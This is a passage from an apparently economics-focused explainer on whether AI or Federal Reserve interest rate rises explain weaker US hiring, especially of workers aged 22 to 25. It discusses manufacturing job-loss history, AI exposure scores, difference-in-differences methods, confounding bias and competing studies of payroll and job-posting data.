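Excluding computer manufacturing, factory output grew by only about 0.2% a year after 2000, and in 2016 it was more than 6% lower than in 2007. Output was barely growing in the industries that lost most of the jobs, so they were not producing much more with fewer people.

Excluding computers also reduces the share of manufacturing's slower job growth that can be attributed to productivity. From 1977 to 2016, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than employment in the private sector as a whole. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85% of that gap with computers included, but only 39% without them. Houseman warns that even this is an accounting result that cannot identify a cause.

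Productivity can also rise for reasons other than automation. When cheap imports close the factories that use the most labour, average output per worker rises even if nothing changes inside the remaining factories. Houseman describes a study of the wooden furniture industry, where employment fell by half between 1997 and 2007. One large plant that appeared to have survived was importing all its wooden furniture from China and making only upholstered furniture. A widely cited report from Ball State University did not account for such possibilities and treated productivity growth as lost jobs. By its method, productivity growth eliminated 3.9 million jobs in the computer industry between 2000 and 2010, more than five times as many as the industry lost.

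### Chinese imports and robots

Refuting a bad argument for automation does not show that trade was responsible. To test that, Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), compared local areas whose industries faced different amounts of competition from China. Towns that made furniture, for example, faced far more than towns that made aircraft parts. American imports might also rise because Americans were buying more, so the researchers used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth. In their main estimate, Chinese competition explains a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or roughly a million jobs.

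Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues extended the work in 2016 and found that China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011. The size of the effect on jobs is still disputed. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that later studies tend to find an effect less than half as large once they correct problems in the original analysis. One problem is that the original estimates combined data from the 1990s with data from after 2000, when the surge in imports really began.

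If the critics are right, Chinese imports might explain only about an eighth of the decline. Attributing the rest to automation would repeat the Ball State mistake. Houseman reviews other studies that found effects from a strong dollar and from companies moving production abroad. Their estimates overlap, so adding them up and subtracting the sum from the total decline would not show how much automation caused.

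*Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, estimated the effect of robots separately by comparing areas more and less exposed to industrial robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In a town with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them working, that would mean 60 more robots and 200 fewer people in work, or about three jobs lost per robot.

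Areas that later received many robots had not been doing worse beforehand, which makes another local cause less likely. Total job losses from robots were modest, though, because the country had few of them. MIT Sloan put the total at about 400,000 jobs. Even if all of them were factory jobs, they would be less than a tenth of the nearly 5 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2016.

Robots are only one kind of automation, and computers also control many machines that are not robots. Houseman cites a study of industries that invested heavily in information technology. If the technology had been replacing workers, it should have cut costs and helped those industries sell more. Instead, where productivity rose quickly, output fell and employment fell even faster, which fits competition from imports better. Another study she reviews found that automation affected manufacturing most in the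 1980s and much less in the 2000s, when most of the jobs disappeared. For the 2000s, the public's explanation, import competition, was closer to the evidence than automation, which many experts preferred.

### What follows for AI

Technology is always advancing, so there is a new technology to blame whenever jobs are scarce. In the early 1960s and again after 2008, the technology explanation gained support while unemployment was high and lost it when unemployment fell, even though technology kept improving. This is a reason to distrust claims that rest only on a new technology appearing during a weak job market. Houseman's work is also a reason to be careful with productivity figures. If a software company lays off people it should never have hired and its sales hold up, its output per worker rises even if AI played no part.

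The earlier alarms are much weaker evidence about what AI is doing now, because there were only a few of them and they concerned machines that could do a narrower range of work. They were also partly true, since tractors and mining machinery did remove millions of jobs. A farmhand who blamed the tractor in 1955 was right about his own job, even though tractors did not cause the country's high unemployment.

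In the 1960s and the 2010s, researchers could settle the dispute by waiting for demand to recover and seeing whether unemployment fell. That test doesn't work in late 2026, because unemployment is already low and the complaint is about weak hiring, especially in certain white-collar occupations. AI could be keeping new programmers from finding a first job even while nearly everyone else has work. A more promising method, used in the studies of imports and robots, is to compare people or places that the suspected cause hit hard with others that it mostly spared.

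## Why is AI easier to test as a cause than interest rates?

Researchers could measure the effect of Chinese imports because the imports competed more with some towns' products, such as furniture, than with others', such as aircraft parts. To study AI, they usually compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Several research groups have published these scores for hundreds of occupations. Scores for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation are scarcer and cruder, so the AI explanation is much easier to test.

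### How researchers make an exposure score

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. One of the most widely used scores comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as a casino cashier cashing cheques for patrons. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality.

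A task is labeled E1 if the chatbot alone would halve the time it takes, E2 if halving the time would take extra software built around the model, and E0 if neither would halve it. The main score, β (beta), gives an E1 task the value 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. E2 tasks count for half because the extra software takes further investment. Tasks that the database lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

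Suppose a restaurant's office assistant has five tasks. The labels for two of them, reservations and purchases, match examples in the researchers' instructions to raters. The labels for the other three follow from the researchers' rules.

| Task | Type | Label | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate menus and letters | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Schedule reservations | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
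| Greet guests at the door | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negotiate purchases | Supplemental | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean and repair equipment | Supplemental | E0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.5 and the weights to 8, so the assistant's score is 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44. The score would be 0.25 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.63 if they counted in full, so it depends heavily on a rough judgement about software that did not yet exist.

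The average occupation scored 0.30 when people rated it and 0.34 when GPT-4 did. Dishwashers and cement masons scored zero. The human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label only about two-thirds of the time, and the human raters mostly did not work in the occupations they rated. The scores are also dated, because the instructions described a model that could handle about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year, and models can now do far more.

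A high score does not mean that AI will replace the worker. Human raters gave interpreters and translators 0.82, which is consistent with either each translator handling twice as many documents or half of all translators losing their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between these outcomes.

### Scores based on what people do with AI

Another kind of score uses records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sorts samples of Claude conversations by the same list of tasks and publishes the results as the Anthropic Economic Index. The paper that introduced the index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), based most of its analysis on a million conversations from one week in December 2024. In a later edition, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use.

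Anthropic has also combined the two kinds of score. Its measure of "observed exposure" counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks where Claude helps a person count half as much as tasks it does by itself. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. For example, the raters marked authorising drug refills and passing the prescription to a pharmacy as fully exposed. A language model could probably speed up this task, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

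Measures of observed AI use depend on who the AI company's customers are, although they do exclude capabilities that nobody uses and that therefore cannot have taken over anyone's work. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but hold 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers produce 0.7% of conversations and hold 8.8% of jobs.

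To test how much this matters, Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. They repeated the calculation with ten sets of usage data from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, keeping everything else the same, and the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. In every release that covered both Claude's consumer and business versions, data from the two gave effects with opposite signs, although the same company had built both and sorted the conversations in the same way.

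When Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the occupations of the whole workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% with Copilot data and by 93% with Claude data. The results of a study that relies on one company's usage data may therefore reflect where that company sells as well as where AI matters.

### Comparing occupations before and after a date

With an exposure score for each occupation, a researcher can use the difference-in-differences method to test whether employment changed more in exposed occupations than in others after AI arrived. Suppose employment falls from 100 to 93 in an occupation with a score of 1 and from 100 to 98 in one with a score of 0. Something other than AI caused the 2% fall in the second occupation, so the method subtracts it from the 7% fall in the first and estimates that AI caused the remaining 5 percentage points.

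To do this for hundreds of occupations at once, researchers estimate an equation such as

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + b(Eᵢ × Pₜ) + eᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is employment in occupation i in month t. Researchers usually take its logarithm, so that small changes in Y are approximately percentage changes.
- aᵢ is a constant for each occupation. It covers lasting differences, such as the country having many more nurses than actuaries.
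- mₜ is a constant for each month, the same for every occupation. It covers anything that changes employment everywhere by the same percentage.
- Eᵢ is the occupation's exposure score.
- Pₜ is 0 before the chosen date, often the release of ChatGPT, and 1 afterwards.
- b is the result. It measures how much more employment changed after the date in an occupation with a score of 1 than in an occupation with a score of 0.
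- eᵢₜ is whatever the other terms do not explain.

In the example, mₜ falls by 2% after the date and b is −5%. We can read b as the effect of AI only if both occupations would have changed by the same percentage without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. To test whether this is plausible, researchers check whether the occupations moved together before the date.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies that combine exposure or usage scores with employment data. One of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records and covers more than 600 occupations. Another study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), treats the release of ChatGPT as a sudden shock and compares highly exposed occupations with a group built from less exposed ones.

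Hundreds of occupations may provide less evidence than the number suggests, because many of the exposed ones are office and computing jobs that rise and fall together. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case of this in a comparison of AI hiring and employment across European countries. Two or three countries accounted for most of the signal, so the sample of 24 provided only about as much evidence as 2.3 independent countries. The smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the effect it found.

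### Why the interest rate drops out

The Federal Reserve's main interest rate is the same for programmers and roofers in any given month. If a rise of five percentage points reduces employment in every occupation by 2%, the whole reduction goes into mₜ, and comparing occupations removes it. This helps a researcher isolate the effect of AI, but it also removes the effect that a researcher studying interest rates wants to measure. That effect can't be recovered from mₜ alone, because mₜ also contains the effects of tariffs, lower immigration and everything else that affected all occupations that month.

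A researcher could instead compare the whole economy before and after a rate rise, but that gives only one economy to study. The timing of rate rises also isn't random, because the Fed raises rates when prices are rising fast, which often happens when employers are short of workers. Job openings were at their peak when it began raising rates in 2022 and might have fallen from such a high level anyway.

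To include interest rates in the comparison, researchers need a score for how sensitive each occupation is to them. Raters can't produce that score from a list of tasks, because the sensitivity comes from the employer's customers and debts. A clerk who prepares invoices for a housebuilder may lose the job when mortgages become expensive, while a clerk who does the same work for a hospital probably won't. Researchers therefore have to estimate the sensitivity from what happened to jobs after earlier rate changes.

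Brynjolfsson and colleagues used two main measures of AI exposure and five alternatives, but only one score for interest rates, which Gregor Zens and colleagues estimated from rate changes before 2020. That score mostly reflects how interest rates affect industries that produce goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office work. In a later note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the score is less detailed by occupation than the AI scores and does not distinguish young workers from older ones, who may react differently.

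### How a missing cause distorts the result

Comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure removes the effect of interest rates only if rates affect both groups equally. If rates tend to affect highly exposed occupations more, the estimated effect of AI will include part of the effect of interest rates. A cause whose effects are correlated with exposure in this way is called a confounder.

The size of the error follows from the equation. Suppose, to keep it simple, that interest rates were low before the chosen date and high after it. If Sᵢ is the occupation's sensitivity to rates, the full equation is

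Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + b(Eᵢ × Pₜ) + c(Sᵢ × Pₜ) + eᵢₜ

where c is how much the rate rise changes employment in an occupation with a sensitivity of 1, compared with an occupation with a sensitivity of 0. Suppose also that sensitivity and exposure are related by

Sᵢ = k + dEᵢ + uᵢ

where k is a constant, d is the slope (how much higher sensitivity is, on average, when exposure is higher by 1) and uᵢ is the part of sensitivity that has nothing to do with exposure. Putting the second equation into the first splits the rate's effect into three parts. The part with k is the same for every occupation and goes into mₜ. The part with uᵢ adds noise. The part with d becomes cd(Eᵢ × Pₜ), which has the same form as the AI term. A researcher who leaves out Sᵢ will therefore estimate b + cd instead of b, and the bias is c × d.

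Suppose AI had no effect on jobs, so b is zero, and the rate rise cut jobs by 10% in fully sensitive occupations. If the slope is 0.6, the bias is −10% × 0.6, or −6%. AI then seems to have cut 6% of jobs in exposed occupations, although interest rates caused the loss. If the slope is −0.2, the bias is +2%, and AI seems to have created jobs.

The error can also distort a real effect. If AI cut jobs by 5% in fully exposed occupations, the researcher would find a loss of 11% with the first slope and 3% with the second. Adding more occupations or months would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. Correcting them would require a good measure of sensitivity, because a poor one would remove only part of the bias.

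Economists don't even agree on whether AI-exposed occupations are more or less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that they are more sensitive, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford find that they are less sensitive. Studies that ignore rates overstate AI's effect if the Google economists are right and understate it if the Stanford team is right.

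### A gap between two groups is not a count of lost jobs

Even if the comparison is free of such errors and AI caused the gap between the groups, we can't tell from the gap how many jobs the economy lost. Imagine 100 jobs in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. A few years after AI arrives, the exposed group has 90 jobs and the other has 110. The exposed group now has 18% fewer jobs than the other (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82), but the economy still has 200 jobs in total.

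The unchanged total also doesn't rule out that AI reduced employment, because that depends on how many jobs there would have been without AI. The table shows three possibilities, each ending with the same 90 and 110 jobs.

| Exposed jobs without AI | Less exposed jobs without AI | Total without AI | Total with AI | Effect of AI on all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | None |
| 110 | 110 | 220 | 200 | 20 lost |
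| 90 | 90 | 180 | 200 | 20 gained |

In the top row, ten people who would have been bookkeepers might have become electricians. Each counts twice in the gap, as a loss to the exposed group and a gain to the other. In the middle row, AI removed 20 exposed jobs and nobody found work elsewhere. In the bottom row, AI removed no exposed jobs, and spending on data centres created 20 construction jobs.

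Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The intercept is the part of the equation that all occupations share, here mₜ, and it combines any effect AI has on every occupation with the effects of interest rates and other common influences. For example, if dismissed office workers stop eating out, waiters lose jobs because of AI even though software can't wait tables. The comparison would treat the waiters as unaffected and therefore understate the job losses AI caused. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own study, where it would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if the rise affected all workers in parallel.

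The payroll study shows the same contrast in real figures. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, a relative gap of 19%, while total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. The researchers' August summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), puts both the gap and the lack of economy-wide job losses in its headline.

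A very large effect would be visible without any of these methods. Anthropic calculates that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. The missing intercept matters for smaller effects, which could be indistinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations.

Published indexes can have a similar problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes an AI hiring index on OECD.AI that compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring. The index rises by about five points if AI hiring grows by 5% and other hiring stays the same, but also if AI hiring stays the same and total hiring falls by 5%. Bertamini and colleagues prove that a regression of employment on such an index can give a positive or negative result when AI has no effect, and zero when it has one. They ask providers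 to publish the underlying numbers, but show that this would remove only one of the sources of error.

Their clearest example comes from outside the job market, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The Claude models' share of comparisons fell from 34.6% to 16.4% in the summer of 2024, as new competitors joined the site and the existing models appeared in fewer comparisons. Against the same opponents, and with the same mix of Claude models, their win rate barely changed, so the drop did not reflect a collapse in quality.

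### Why AI gets more studies

A researcher studying AI and jobs can download a score of each occupation's exposure to AI, match it to employment data and have a first result within weeks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than 20 recent papers on similar questions. Economists have studied interest rates for much longer, but mostly for their effect on the whole economy. A study of how the 2022 rate increases affected junior accountants would need a score of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which nobody has made.

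The number of studies on a cause is therefore a better guide to how easy the cause is to test than to how large its effect is. More studies also make it more likely that at least one will find a striking result by chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If 20 independent teams tested a cause that had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would find a significant result. With two teams, the chance would be 10%. Reporters are more likely to write about the team that found something, so the public may hear about AI several times for each time it hears about interest rates.

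Many studies of AI and job losses use the same exposure scores and the same starting date, so a confounder that distorts one probably distorts the others in the same direction. Twenty such studies that agree may therefore be little better as evidence than one.

An explanation can also survive because it is hard to test. If a careful study finds that AI explains little of a decline, people who blame interest rates may attribute the rest to them. But as with the lost factory jobs that Chinese imports do not account for, the unexplained part is not evidence for any particular cause. The effect of interest rates has to be tested separately.

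### What is easier to measure about interest rates

Interest rates are easier to test than AI in two ways. Researchers know exactly how high the rate was on any day and when it changed, but they don't know how much AI a typical employer was using or when it began to have an effect.

Exposure scores don't measure whether workers use AI, so two bookkeepers have the same score even if one uses AI all day and the other's employer forbids it. If the errors in the scores are random, they make the estimated effect too small. When half of the variation in scores is random error, the estimate is about half the true effect. Studies that rely on exposure could therefore miss real job losses. Data on which firms have adopted AI can help, though these firms also differ from others in ways that affect hiring.

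The starting date is just as uncertain. Most studies use ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but GitHub's Copilot, which completes lines of code for programmers, had become publicly available that June. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software until March 2023, and did not release a version with data protection for large companies until August 2023. ChatGPT probably began to affect most employers even later.

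*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single date separates the time before AI from the time after it. ChatGPT's release suddenly made the public aware of AI, but the models had already been improving steadily. The length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Employers could also cut jobs or freeze hiring in anticipation of AI, so its effect could begin before the technology works.

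Choosing the wrong start date for AI's effect can make the estimated job loss too small or too large. Suppose AI had no effect on exposed occupations in 2023 but made their employment 9% lower in both 2024 and 2025. A study that counts all three years as "after" would report an average loss of 6%, a third less than the loss in the later years. But if exposed occupations had already begun to weaken in early 2022, as Frank and colleagues find in unemployment insurance records, a study that uses November 2022 as the start date could blame AI for a decline that began before it.

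The Fed publishes the date and size of each interest rate change. Banks and investors often anticipate the changes, and employers may take a year or more to react, so the dates are an imperfect guide to when the effects begin, as they are for AI. But rates have risen and fallen many times, so researchers can check whether the same occupations suffered in earlier episodes. They can't do this for generative AI, which has arrived only once.

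Frank and colleagues used the interest rate's exact history to control for it without scoring each occupation's sensitivity to rates. They multiplied each occupation group's AI exposure by the interest rate in each period and added this to their equation. Exposed occupations had seemed to suffer a large increase in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but once the new term was included, the effect specific to that period was no longer statistically significant.

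This shows how much a missing cause can matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and 2023, just as generative AI began to spread, so the new term could have absorbed some of AI's effect. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only when rates and AI move in different directions, as they did once rates began to fall while the models kept improving. Unemployment insurance records also leave out most people who have never had a job, so they are poorly suited to detecting an AI effect on first-time hiring.

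## Did interest rates, not AI, cut hiring of young workers?

The most discussed evidence that AI is causing job losses concerns workers aged 22 to 25. In American payroll records, their numbers have fallen in occupations exposed to AI and risen in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who documented the gap, think AI may explain part of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists, think the Federal Reserve caused it by raising interest rates in 2022.

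### What the payroll records show

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers with a total of more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with complete records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by the β exposure score, using GPT-4's ratings, and divided them into fifths.

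Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The 19% gap is the fall in the first group relative to the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

The exposed occupations accounted for 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so an 11% decline there removed about 6% of the group's jobs. Growth in the other occupations made up for most of that loss. By contrast, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

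The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. Employers hired young people at a lower rate in both groups, but after 2022 the rate fell further in the most exposed occupations.

Earlier versions of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported smaller relative declines, of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. The increase to 19% is partly due to a change of method. The earlier figures came from a regression that adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, while the new one comes from the simple comparison above. By that comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months. The researchers call their results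 "early, descriptive indicators" and say they have not estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet ranked occupations by the same exposure score and studied 238 million American job postings that Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began to raise rates and months before ChatGPT appeared, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

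Employment falls some time after hiring does. When an employer stops advertising jobs, its workforce shrinks only as people leave and are not replaced. A decline in employment that appears after November 2022 could therefore result from decisions employers made in spring 2022.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 6% of large American businesses in a Census Bureau survey were using AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10% planned to within six months. The survey may miss staff who used chatbots without telling their managers, but an employer seems unlikely to stop hiring because of software it was not planning to use.

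They argue that exposed jobs suffered more because many are in the industries that depend most on the cost of capital and on confidence in the economy. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They also note that postings for exposed occupations fell more than postings for other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI cannot have been the reason.

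This is the weaker part of their case, because 62% of the most exposed workers are in other industries and the argument does not measure how strongly interest rates affect each industry. The evidence from 2020 is also mixed, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring fell less in exposed occupations during the pandemic, whatever happened to job advertisements.

The dates are much firmer. Google sells AI and has a reason to want it cleared of blame, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have no such reason, and they later examined Lightcast postings too. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found little sign of a separate fall in demand for workers that AI would explain.

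### Why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet use an imaginary occupation to show that the age pattern could be misleading. It has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65. Each year 100 people retire, and employers normally replace them with 100 people aged 22. If employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, everyone gets a year older, with these results:

| Age | Workers before | Workers after the freeze | Change |
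|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26 to 30 | 500 | 500 | None |
| 31 to 65 | 3,500 | 3,500 | None |
| All ages | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2% |

If an occupation stopped hiring workers of every age, only its youngest group would shrink. Over a year, the group aged 26 to 30 would lose its 30-year-olds but gain the people who were 25, so its size would not change. The youngest group would lose its 25-year-olds and gain nobody. This weakens one argument for blaming AI, which is that experienced workers in the same occupations did not suffer, because almost any cause of a hiring freeze would leave their numbers unchanged.

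The example does not yet explain a gap between occupations, since a freeze everywhere would cut the youngest group by 25% everywhere. A gap could appear if hiring fell further in exposed occupations, but that larger fall is what needs explaining. It could also appear if exposed occupations recruit people at a later age. A warehouse may hire most of its new staff at 18. After a year's freeze it has no 18-year-olds, but its group aged 22 to 25 is still full because last year's 21-year-olds have joined it. An accounting firm that recruits graduates at 22 loses a quarter of that group. The same freeze has then opened a 25% gap between accountants and warehouse staff aged 22 to 25, without any effect from AI.

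Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that differences in starting age could contribute to the gap, and they checked groups where those differences should matter less. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so differences in starting age are unlikely to explain all of it.

Their main reply to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap was still growing in June 2026, although the Fed stopped raising rates in the summer of 2023 and later lowered them. In the example, a one-year hiring freeze opens a 25% gap, which stays the same for the next three years while the missing class moves through the age group, and then closes. For a gap to widen for more than three years, hiring in exposed occupations has to stay weak throughout.

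That rules out a brief shock in 2022, but not a lasting one. Suppose that from November 2022 employers in exposed occupations hired 21% fewer 22-year-olds each year than they would have if hiring had kept pace with other occupations. The youngest group would fall about five percentage points further behind each year, and the gap would reach 14% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The actual gaps were 15% and 19%. So the gap could have widened steadily even if the hiring shortfall never grew. Either AI or interest rates that stayed well above their 2021 level could have caused a lasting shortfall.

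In real occupations, people also join at 23 or 24, and many leave within a year or two. The group would therefore adjust faster than in the example, so a single drop in hiring would stop widening the gap sooner. This makes it somewhat harder to blame the continued widening on 2022 alone. If the gap keeps growing well into 2027, hiring of young people in exposed jobs must have weakened again since 2022.

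### What hiring records add

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022, with junior postings levelling off sooner. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, we would expect junior postings to have fallen more. But job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI led employers to post more vacancies, with less intention of filling them.

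Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, counts hires directly, using government records that link employers to their workers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but was stable in less exposed industries. Most of the decline came from a sudden and lasting drop in hiring.

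Tucker also compared young people with older workers in the same industries, and found that hiring of the young, both for new jobs and to replace people who had left, dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. Measuring hiring avoids the problem in the imaginary occupation, because a worker who moves into an older age group isn't counted as a new hire.

The hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025. Tucker attributes this to a fall in the number of jobs. If employment falls from 100 to 88, about 18 hires a year give the same rate that 20 gave before. The recovery therefore does not mean that as many young people were finding work as in 2022.

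### Are exposed jobs more sensitive to interest rates?

High interest rates can explain the gap only if they hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates used in this dispute comes from *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020), which estimated how changes in rates affected unemployment in 32 occupation groups.

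Both sides cite that paper as support. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to its finding that workers whose tasks are easy to automate suffer most when rates rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the paper's estimates of rate sensitivity for each occupation and compared them with AI exposure. They found that more exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI.

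Both can be right. Research done before 2020 probably counted repetitive work, such as running a machine or sorting forms, as easy to automate, while language models are better at writing and programming. The comparison by occupation is more relevant because it uses a score made for language models.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the measure in two ways. They split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half, and in both halves employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell more than average. They also added the measure to a regression as a control. Among firms with records going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth without the control, and 17.8 points behind with it. In the larger sample that begins in 2021, the control reduced the gap by about a tenth,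 from 19.3 points to 17.4.

When a control for interest rates changes almost nothing, either rates do not explain the gap or the measure is too poor to pick up their effect. The measure may be too poor because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede, it uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods industries. It is also coarse. Their regression covers 608 occupations, so if the scores come from the 32 groups, about 19 occupations share each score on average. The measure also probably leaves out graduates looking for a first job, because it tracks unemployment by occupation and they have no previous occupation.

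Tucker also measured how industries responded to interest rate changes that surprised investors, which come closer to an experiment than changes made in response to a tight job market. On average, employment, hiring and separations did not react especially strongly in AI-exposed industries.

Tucker then added up the estimated effects of past surprises to estimate what would have happened without them. Surprises through 2023 may have caused up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12% decline, interest rates account for at most 3 percentage points and other causes for at least 9. The method may understate the effect of rates, though, because investors expected many of the increases, and higher borrowing costs can discourage hiring even when they are expected.

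The main evidence for the interest-rate explanation comes from Frank and colleagues. Their estimate of AI's effect after ChatGPT's release was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the Fed's interest rate. Workers in occupations exposed to AI are normally much less likely to claim unemployment benefits than workers with low exposure, such as construction workers. That gap shrank from early 2022, and a Fed rate of 5% was enough to account for most of the change.

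This result conflicts less with the Stanford study than it seems to, because benefit claims come mostly from experienced workers who lost a job, while the Stanford gap comes from young people not being hired. Interest rates could explain most of the change among experienced workers but much less of the decline in first jobs.

### A test that could not decide, and two earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built a new measure of interest rate sensitivity from public data. They estimated how employment in 300 industries responded to surprise rate changes between 2000 and 2019, and ranked the industries by the size of the response. Before using this ranking, one should check whether the industries at the top lost the most jobs after the Fed raised rates in 2022.

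In a check of the ranking, the occupations rated most sensitive to interest rates did only about 3% worse than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Meng and Chen sorted occupations by rate sensitivity, young workers in the most sensitive ones had, if anything, gained ground, the opposite of what the interest-rate explanation predicts. Dropping the most sensitive fifth of occupations barely changed the gap linked to AI exposure. But because the ranking failed its check, these results can't rule out interest rates as a cause, as Meng and Chen acknowledge.

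Their comparison with earlier recessions is more informative. Using the same Census data as Tucker and today's exposure scores, they tracked young workers (22 to 24) and older ones (35 to 44) in exposed and other industries during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

| Change in employment | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | Since 2022 |
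|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young workers, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older workers, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young workers' gap minus older workers' gap | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row measures how much further young workers fell behind in exposed industries than older workers did. It is nearly the same in all three periods, although generative AI did not exist in the first two. So the fact that young workers fell behind in these industries is not by itself evidence of AI's effect. It is not evidence of high interest rates in particular either, since the Fed was cutting rates in both earlier recessions. The common factor in those periods was employers' reluctance to hire.

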